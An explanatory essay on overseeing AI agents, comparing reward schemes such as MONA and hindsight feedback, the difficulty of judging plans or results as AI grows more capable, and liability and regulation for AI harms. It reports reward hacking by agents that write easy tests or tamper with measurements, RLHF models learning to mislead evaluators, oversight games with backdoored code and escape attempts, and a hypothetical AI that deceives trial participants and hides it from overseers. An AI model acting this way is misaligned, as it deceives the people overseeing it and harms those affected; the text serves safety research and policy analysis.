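MONA keeps results from the person who gives the reward, while RLHS shows that person simulated results. Both can be right because they protect against different mistakes. The shopping chatbot can change what a customer believes about a television but not the television's resolution, so showing the customer the truth removes the reward for lying. The programming agent can change the test results themselves by writing easy tests, so it helps to stop rewarding its test writing based on those results.

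The experiment on summaries also used simulated consequences, but the agent still cheated because the scoring favored decisions that used the forbidden fact. Hindsight can correct a bad forecast but not bad scoring. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that, for future AI systems more capable than people, it will be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step deception in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

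The clinic's developer might need both methods. An agent that recommends billing software should get its reward only after someone has seen how the software performs, because it could easily oversell the product. An agent that sets billing rules and sorts patients' complaints shouldn't get credit for a fall in complaints, because it could distort the count. If an agent could both oversell its plans and distort their results, neither method would be enough, and the developer would need information from a source the agent can't influence.

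### Seeing the results without rewarding them

Rohin Shah, senior author of the *MONA* paper, had pointed out in reply to Ngo that approval doesn't have to come before the results. An overseer can let the agent finish the job, look at everything that happened, and then rate each action separately. Shah gave the example of an AI that played a boat-racing game and learned to drive in circles instead of finishing the race, because circling scored more points. A person rating the boat's individual moves would not have approved of the circling.

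When to judge an AI agent's work and whether to judge its actions or their results are separate choices. A developer could judge an action late, for example by reading the agent's log three months after a billing change and marking down the step that hid the complaint form, even though complaints fell. A developer could also judge results early, by forecasting in March how many claims insurers will pay in June and rewarding the agent based on the forecast.

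Ngo replied that late approval brings back the danger of manipulation. If an agent's first ten actions lead the overseer to overrate the resulting situation, she will approve of all ten, just as ordinary training would reward them. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before judging it. Discussing MONA in 2025, Shah recommended that the overseer of an AI that uses a computer should see the immediate effect of each action. She would then notice when it had clicked the wrong link, but the agent would have little chance to set up a misleading result. Judging late also exposes the overseer to hindsight bias.

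Two methods from October 2026 use an AI model that judges with hindsight to train a model that lacks it. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a "teacher" model sees the original task, the agent's action and its consequences. The teacher reassesses the action piece by piece, and training moves the agent, which didn't know the consequences when it acted, toward the teacher's judgment.

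*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) instead trains a model to forecast. Before a task, the model writes down what it will need to know or what could go wrong. A teacher that has information from the finished attempt assesses the same forecast, and training brings the model's judgment before the task closer to the teacher's judgment afterward. At the clinic, an agent trained this way might learn to mention the pharmacy's forgotten software in its plan, before anyone approves the deletion.

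Both methods use results to improve judgments that an agent must make without knowing the results, but they can be only as good as their information about those results. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* uses verified rewards to determine what kind of lesson to draw from each attempt. If an agent fooled the verifier, the method could teach the next version to plan to fool it again.

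## Whether plans or results become harder to judge as AI grows more capable

Training on approval works only if the overseer can recognize a good plan, and training on results works only if she can measure the results properly. As agents become better than people at their work, she could lose either ability and would then have to rely more on the other.

### Plans that nobody can follow

In March 2016, top players thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a blunder, but AlphaGo won the game. It had placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players would hardly ever play so early. The program estimated that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000.

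In the fourth game, AlphaGo misjudged the position after a brilliant move by Lee and made several moves that also baffled the commentators. This time the moves were bad, and AlphaGo lost. A person approving moves in advance would have had to tell the good strange moves from the bad ones before anyone knew who would win.

Christiano described a general form of this problem in a 2018 interview. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether its consequences are good, or they can refuse. If they always refuse what they don't understand, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

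An overseer who signs off judges the result instead of the plan. Christiano pointed out elsewhere that an overseer who accepts an action because it seemed to work is exposed to any problems the agent knows about and she doesn't. For example, a particle accelerator may produce the right collisions but have a flaw that only its designer could recognize. Refusing to sign off puts her at a greater disadvantage when others don't refuse. Christiano considered competition almost the only reason AI is dangerous, because people who go slowly lose out to those who go fast.

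Better tools help overseers, but the agents also improve. By the time people can follow the argument for this accelerator, a newer AI may be proposing a design that depends on harder physics.

Still, the manager can check much of a plan, such as whether staff will compare the databases before the deletion, without following its reasoning. People may be able to understand what an agent will affect and what access it needs long after its reasons for expecting success become too hard to follow.

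### Results that nobody can trace

More capable agents will also get larger jobs, whose results take longer to arrive. Judging these jobs by early indicators helps only as long as those indicators still predict the final results.

Larger jobs also leave less to compare their results with. The manager could estimate the effect of her new rules for repeat appointments only because the rules for first appointments stayed the same. If one agent sets the rules for every clinic in the country, insurers will adapt, and there will be no unaffected clinics to use for comparison.

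Even an obvious failure can be hard to trace to its cause. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a company of 100 workers whose product works only if all 100 do their jobs correctly. The company can't afford repeated tests. When the product fails, a worker who built one connector can't tell whether the connector was at fault, and finding out would be an expensive project.

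Suppose 100 workers make a product that works only if all of them do their jobs right. If each worker independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the product works 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). When it fails, the chance that any particular worker made a mistake rises from 1% to 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes 100 steps or hands parts of a job to 100 other agents.

A capable agent may also be able to change the measurements. Christiano gave the example of an AI that earns a high reward whenever its user appears not to have been attacked. The AI can earn this by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. MONA can remove the incentive for such tampering in training, but it doesn't give the user a way to find out whether an attack took place.

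A plan can become too hard to follow even in a small task, as happened in Go, because the AI is better at it than the person judging the plan. Results become harder to judge mostly when people give an agent a bigger job or more access, which they can decline to do.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many hopes for overseeing advanced AI depend on people being able to check work they couldn't have done themselves. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Likewise, a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

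An example from mathematics in 2026 supports this idea. The Jacobian conjecture proposed that a function built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial function if a certain determinant, which describes how the function stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a counterexample that the AI model Fable had helped to find. Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A checker only has to multiply out the determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output.

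Long proofs lack such a shortcut, but mathematicians can write them in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to do this for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

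*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, discusses a geometry conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Its author didn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics, and concluded that informal expert review will not be enough by itself as AI arguments become increasingly superhuman. With a formal proof, a person has to read only the theorem's statement and definitions.

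But someone still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. A program that compared every record in the clinic's two databases could let the manager accept a copying method she doesn't understand. If it ran the comparison in the wrong direction, like the agent's improvised check, it would still pass a copy with missing patients. A program also checks only what it is asked to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but objected that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit, which no proof checker could have detected.

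Results in physics can be hard to judge because the answer key itself may be wrong. Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations with definite answers. The model's final answer was right on 49 of them, but several of these correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The researchers could settle these disagreements because a typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less.

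No program or answer key can settle a disagreement about public policy. If an AI proposes a new tax on housing, people who agree about its effects may still disagree about whether those effects are good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the more easily AI learns it. If so, AI's most impressive achievements will come disproportionately from fields where checking is easy, which will make checking look easier in general than it is.

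### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thinks that Christiano's optimism about delegating work to AI depends on an unrealistic view of checking. Wentworth argues that thorough research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, will usually reveal faults that make its owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. AI might likewise do bad AI safety research whose faults people don't notice.

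One commenter reported the opposite experience, that a closer look at popular products mostly reveals clever ideas. Another researcher, who shares Christiano's view, replied that Wentworth had changed the claim, which is that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against this claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them.

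Wentworth also has a counterexample to the narrower claim. Anyone can write a computer program that will eventually stop, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. Christiano replied that buyers don't need such a method, because they can send back any program that doesn't clearly stop and ask for one that does.

Wentworth then noted that work designed to fool its checker may look clear. Christiano replied that another AI could look for the trick, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He asked for examples of software security holes that people could not confirm even after someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, since people would rarely notice such holes. Christiano thought people could at least look for flaws that take ten or even a hundred hours to confirm, and could settle disputes about software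 by trying the attack.

Another participant noted that even when an AI points out one flaw after another, people still have no grounds to believe that no flaws remain.

Christiano's claim is enough to justify delegating most ordinary work. If the manager can check a report in an hour that would have taken her a week to write, she gains from delegating it even if she misses a few errors. But if a single missed fault in the copied records would lose them forever, she needs checking to be reliable, and it isn't enough for checking to be easier than copying.

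Sending back unclear plans also has the drawback that Christiano identified in the accelerator example. It is safe, but it gives up every good plan that people can't understand, and there may be more of those as AI improves.

### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the first using models that imitate people's ratings, and the second for passing two simple tests like those people tend to write when they check a program.

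The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
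| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training, but the story model made up more convincing evidence and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

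In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward arguments only for how they sounded.

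Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with complete stories, a newer model that could handle them, and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%, and they found no reward hacking. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations.

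Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that such cuts are common in popular training software. They had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose because real people don't have time to check long documents.

The original result is therefore weak evidence about training in general. Both experiments fit the narrower conclusion that a model learns to persuade when its judge can't see the facts. Greater ability didn't cause the problem here, since the newer model did better once it and its judge had the story. But as agents do longer jobs, their judges will more often see only a small part of what matters.

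### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They used Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare each model's skill in each role with its general ability. A 400-point gap means the higher-rated side wins about ten times out of 11.

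| Game | What the Guard does | Guard's estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points more able in general | Who gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find a secret killer | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden behavior in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
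| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate is not much of an exception. These figures are estimates from fitted curves. They already assume the best number of stages in a chain where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed for the chain to work.

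The last column suggests that oversight doesn't have to get worse as AI improves. In three of the games, the Guard would win more often if it and the Houdini improved equally. It would win less often in Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but were no better at hiding it.

The numbers probably won't carry over to real agents. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and the researchers had instructed them to be deceptive. The games are also much simpler than real work. Wargames measured how well models describe an escape, which may have little to do with how well they could carry one out.

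In a more recent study, Canale and Soulis had five models supervise agents live in a simulated online shop. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best. They also reasoned most, writing about six and nine times as much, respectively, at each check as GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download. This suggests that a cheaper supervisor can make up for some lack of ability by reasoning more, though five models are too few to be sure.

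The supervisors also intervened in 18% of the strongest agent's successful runs, compared with 8% for weaker agents. One possible reason is that a stronger agent's good work more often looks wrong to its supervisor, as AlphaGo's move did to the commentators. The difference is based on only 21 interventions, which did almost no harm.

### AI judges of plans and results

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposes using AI to help people check AI. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if another model points to a possible bug, a person can fairly easily decide whether it is real.

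Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, says human code review worked because people wrote and reviewed code at similar speeds. No developer writes 10,000 meaningful lines a day, but AI can produce that much plausible code. He therefore argues that the only stable arrangement is for AI to both write and review code.

AI judges could help evaluate both plans and results. Before the clinic's agent deletes the old database, a second model could search the network for software that still reads it, and might find that the pharmacy's software does. After a billing change, a model could recode every appointment instead of the small sample a person would have time for.

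An AI judge may share the agent's faults. If the same model chooses and reviews billing codes, it will probably find the more expensive of two defensible codes reasonable both times. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent them.

Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued in December 2022 about whether AI supervisors could keep up with AI planners. In Christiano's proposal, developers train a planning AI on people's judgments of its decisions, and a supervising AI helps people make those judgments. Alfour offered a way this could fail:

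1. The supervisor and the people learn to evaluate plans that reach up to a day ahead.
2. The planner learns to avoid plans that they would recognize as bad.
3. The planner gains the ability to plan years ahead.
4. It proposes a plan whose harm lies years in the future, and they approve it.

Christiano asked what in the third step would improve the planner but not the supervisor. In the simplest version of the proposal, the planner and supervisor are two parts of one model and learn from the same data. Alfour suggested that the planner would learn by trying things in the world, such as testing ten teaching methods and finding that only the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results of those trials too.

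Alfour then raised a different worry, that the planner would spread its work across tools and other systems and the supervisor would see less and less of what mattered. Christiano thought this mostly came back to the problem of evaluating plans, since the planner's decisions to build or join such systems are plans that the supervisor can evaluate. They ran out of time before settling the matter.

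Christiano's question is a good one, because planners won't necessarily improve faster than supervisors. But his answer shows only that the supervisor could know as much as the planner, not that its answers to people would reflect what it knows. Christiano described his own research as focusing on cases where they don't. Training rewards answers that people judge to be accurate, so if people can't check an answer about events years away, a convincing one may score as well as a true one.

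*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. Using AI to do AI research could narrow the gap by giving people better tools, or widen it by increasing the need for oversight. Even with good tools, a company may skip oversight to save money or time.

### Different tasks, different difficulties

No single trend covers all these cases. What gets harder depends on how people can check the task and how far its effects spread.

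| Kind of task | Judging the plan as AI improves | Judging the result as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the finished work, as with a formal proof or a copied database | Less necessary, though people still have to state correctly what to check | Stays easy |
| The result is quick and clear but the reasons are obscure, as in Go | Harder | Stays easy, at least for the whole game |
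| The effects are slow or widespread, or the agent can influence the measurements, as with billing rules for a whole country | Harder, although people can still read the limits and the access requested | Much harder |
| People disagree about what counts as success, as with a tax on housing | Harder | Harder, and better measurement won't settle it |

The accelerator belongs in the second row if we are judging whether it produces the right collisions, and in the third if we are judging whether it will be safe for 30 years. Many of an agent's small decisions belong in the third row too. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research which found that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to do and hard to verify. An agent can choose billing codes quickly, but checking them means going back to what happened at each appointment.

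People can also move a task from one row to another. The clinic's copy belongs in the first row only because someone can write a program to compare the two databases. The billing rules move from the third row toward the second if the clinic tries them on a random half of its claims, keeps the agent away from the complaint records, and waits for the insurers to answer. They move back toward the third row if a company gives one agent control of billing at every clinic at once.

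## Liability after harm and regulation before it when the AI cannot be punished

If that company's agent overcharged patients at every clinic in the country, the patients could sue the company, but suing the agent would get them nothing. An AI system owns no property and is not a legal person, so a court can't fine or imprison it. The law can influence it only through the firms that build, sell or use it.

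*Liability* makes a firm pay for harm that has already happened, so it is a kind of after-the-fact review. *Safety regulation* sets requirements that a firm must meet whether or not anyone has been hurt, and sometimes requires the firm to get official permission before acting.

### How the prospect of paying makes a firm careful

Suppose a developer can spend $50,000 on a test that cuts the chance of a $2 million billing error from 10% to 2%. The test prevents $160,000 of expected harm, and a developer that expects to pay for every error will buy it. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, the test saves the developer $40,000, so the developer will probably skip it.

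*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two main liability rules that courts use. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Strict liability is easier to apply, because the court has to measure only the harm. It also gives a firm a reason to run fewer agents. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer.

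The law already makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work. Shavell's reasons are that an employer often understands the danger better than the employee and usually has more money. Both reasons apply to a developer and its agent, but an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and the law doesn't regard a program as able to commit one. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way around this within negligence law. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, courts could let the victim take the case to a jury without any further evidence that the developer was careless.

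### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that determine which method works better.

One consideration is who knows more about the risk. A firm that knows more than the regulator can fit its precautions to its own circumstances, which favors liability. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do. But Ramakrishnan notes that nobody yet understands some of the worst risks well, such as AI systems escaping human control, and a firm that underestimates a risk will take too little care even if it expects to pay in full for the harm.

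The choice between liability and regulation also depends on whether the firm could pay for the harm. A developer can usually afford to compensate patients who were billed incorrectly, but not the victims of a pandemic that someone started with its model's help.

Liability deters a firm only if the firm also expects to be sued. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it.

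The last is the cost of running the system. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a $2,000 sprinkler system that cuts a restaurant's risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Suppose checking for sprinklers costs $500. A regulator spends that on every restaurant, but a court checks only after a fire, so with a 1% risk the average cost is $5 per restaurant. This saving matters for the thousands of clinics that might use agents, but much less for the handful of companies that build the most capable models, because a regulator could inspect all of those companies.

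These considerations favor liability for an agent's ordinary billing errors, which patients notice and the responsible firm can afford to compensate, and regulation for rare disasters.

### Using both

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed why it is often best to combine the two. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm the accident would do. The best level of care is the one that minimizes

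x + p(x)h

A firm that faces only liability instead minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that somebody sues and y is what the firm owns. It takes the right amount of care only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm could pay for all the harm. A regulator has a different problem. Because it can't see how much harm each firm could do, it sets one standard for the average firm, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

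In Shavell's numerical example, the firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only control, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| What each firm owns, and the chance of a lawsuit | Which works better alone | Best standard when firms face both |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000, 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000, 50% | Regulation | $86.12, and liability adds nothing |

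In the first row, the $70 standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. The others spend more than $70 because they expect lawsuits. The regulator can therefore relax the standard for the safest firms without making the dangerous ones careless. In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm go beyond the standard.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives another reason to combine liability with regulation, which applies even if firms can always pay and victims always sue. In their model, a firm under a negligence rule doesn't know exactly how much care a court will demand. If it is nearly sure, a little extra care makes it almost certain to avoid liability, so it may spend too much. If it has very little idea, extra care barely changes its chance of losing, so it spends too little.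 With a legal minimum, the firm knows that no court will accept less, so it takes more care. Because the firm then does more than the minimum, the best minimum is lower than the ideal level of care.

Their example of a technology with very uncertain standards was genetic engineering. AI developers are in a similar position today, since courts have only begun to decide what reasonable care means for them. The result also implies that a regulatory minimum makes things worse if firms are already too careful.

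### When the harm is bigger than the firm

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $1 million. If a $2 million precaution halved the risk, it would reduce the expected harm by $5 million but the firm's expected liability by only $500,000, so the firm would not take it.

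Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability for such firms, because a bankrupt firm loses everything under strict liability no matter how careful it was, but a careful firm may escape a negligence claim. The table adds up the costs in one of his examples, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster.

| Safety measures | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
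|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, for $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, for $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, for $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are best for everyone. If courts excuse any developer that took the advanced measures, the developer will take them, because they would cost it $50 million and it would expect to pay $60 million with the basic ones. But if courts require the comprehensive measures, it will go back to the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore improves on strict liability in this example, but it can't get the developer to take the comprehensive measures.

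### Charging disasters to near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making AI firms pay for the risk of a disaster while they still can. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add *punitive damages* (damages beyond compensation) for the catastrophe the firm risked.

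Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of a near miss. If a court charges the firm $1 billion for a near miss, the firm's expected payment is also $10 million, so it has the right incentive.

In Weil's example, an AI running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. If the jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Split among the participants, that gives each of them $20 million on top of compensation.

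This simplified example charges the whole $2 billion once, which gives the right incentive only if such an injury was almost certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the award should be $20 billion. Weil's fuller formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, allows for this:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm too large for the firm to pay for, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm that the firm could pay for. The last fraction raises the award for injuries that are closely linked to the catastrophe. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of this measure over all the harms the firm could pay for.

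Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done. This estimate would make the award too small whenever the near miss was unlikely, because the actual harm would then be much larger than the expected harm.

A large enough award also brings back the original problem, that the firm cannot pay. The firm worth $100 million could pay only a tenth of the $1 billion charge. It would face the full $10 million in expected costs only if near misses were at least 10% likely, because the charge for each could then be $100 million or less. Weil accepts a version of this objection and agrees that the method works badly when a catastrophe is unlikely to come with warning shots. The method also fails if the cheapest way to prevent small harms does little to prevent large ones.

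Another objection is that American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil replies that punitive damages exist to correct for compensation that deters too little, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. This answers the objection about malice better than the one about size, because a legislature can't simply override a constitutional limit.

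Critics also doubt that juries can estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury can make a better one than a regulator because it has seen the system fail. But in his formula, N is the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it released the system. The jury would have to put aside much of what it learned from the failure, which hindsight bias makes difficult.

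Some worry that strict liability, which Weil also favors, would discourage useful innovation. Weil answers that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize benefits that developers don't capture. Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact sufficiently well-targeted subsidies. Weil also argues that negligence law requires only established safety practices, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better ones. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so that incentive may matter more for AI than for most products.

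Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the charge would change behavior much, because the signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. As a backup, Weil proposes requiring liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer or its own investors agreed to cover the risk. The insurer would thus approve models in advance, and Weil calls this a hybrid of the two methods.

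### Firms that would prefer not to know

Liability can also make firms less careful. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results become evidence for anyone who later sues. They help show that the model caused the harm, and they can expose the developer to punitive damages for releasing the model anyway. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason to avoid testing. The problem is worse for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks.

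How a developer releases a model can also affect what anyone can prove. If people use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log what they do. If anyone can download the model, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show that the attacker used it. A developer afraid of lawsuits may therefore offer the model for download, even though that is riskier. Under a negligence rule, it at least has to consider that a jury may find this choice careless.

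Lawsuits can also reveal information. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have a strong incentive to look for evidence of it, but they start looking only after someone has been harmed. Families who have sued OpenAI over suicides, for example, allege that the company cut short its safety testing.

A firm that already owes more than it can pay has a reason to gamble. Suppose a firm worth $100 million expects to owe $300 million in damages. If it carries on cautiously, its owners will end up with nothing. Rushing out a new model offers a 10% chance of earning $500 million and a 20% chance of causing another $1 billion in harm. Success would leave the owners with $300 million after damages, so the gamble is worth $30 million to them. The extra harm would cost them nothing because the firm already can't pay what it owes, but the expected extra harm to everyone else is $200 million. Ramakrishnan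 fears that a developer in financial trouble might race even faster to build superhuman AI.

Ramakrishnan suggests laws that could reduce these problems, such as extra damages for a developer that failed to look for the harm or to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired any such investigators. But he doubts such changes would be enough, and concludes that governments must require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs. In 2024, he argued that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now says they are emerging.

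### Making others pay, or paying in advance

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe it caused, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Each would then have a reason to watch its competitors, share safety tools and agree on common standards. Developers might take more risks if they expected others to pay, so in the simplest version the responsible firm must use up its own money first.

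Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests approximating from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These reflect a firm's size better than its care, so a developer that doubled its safety testing might still owe just as much. The proposal also depends on courts finding developers liable, and even the whole industry might be unable to pay for a bad enough catastrophe.

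Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run and that the government cover their liability in return. Shavell had explained that paying in advance helps because a firm with $100,000 can't pay for $1 million of harm, but can pay a $10,000 tax if the harm has a 1% chance of happening. Trout's fee would depend on estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty their best strategy. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

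The US government has insured nuclear plants in a similar way, but based the fee on a plant's maximum power. As Trout says, this can't have encouraged any precaution except building a smaller plant. Trout's proposed fee would rise with computing power, but could fall as experts became convinced that the models were safer.

For the firm worth $100 million with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, the arrangements compare as follows:

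| Arrangement | What the firm expects to pay | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $1 million, while victims bear $9 million | Victims who can trace the harm and sue |
| Charges for near misses | Up to $10 million | Near misses that are common enough and resemble the disaster |
| Shared residual liability | $1 million, while other developers expect to pay $9 million | Developers that can see and influence what their competitors do |
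| A fee in advance | $10 million | An honest and roughly accurate estimate before anything has gone wrong |

The near-miss charge and the fee could both deter a catastrophe that would leave no court to sue in, because the firm pays before the catastrophe happens. But the fee depends entirely on estimates made in advance, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against.

### The law in December 2026

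The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These rules should make lawsuits more likely to succeed. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A European patient harmed by a missing allergy record could sue under it, but the clinic couldn't use it to recover the cost of its lost database.

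The EU's AI Act also lets regulators act before anyone is hurt. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

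In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, argues that a licensing system exists in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration has refused to publish details of how it tests models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a legal minimum makes firms more careful partly because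 they know exactly what it is.

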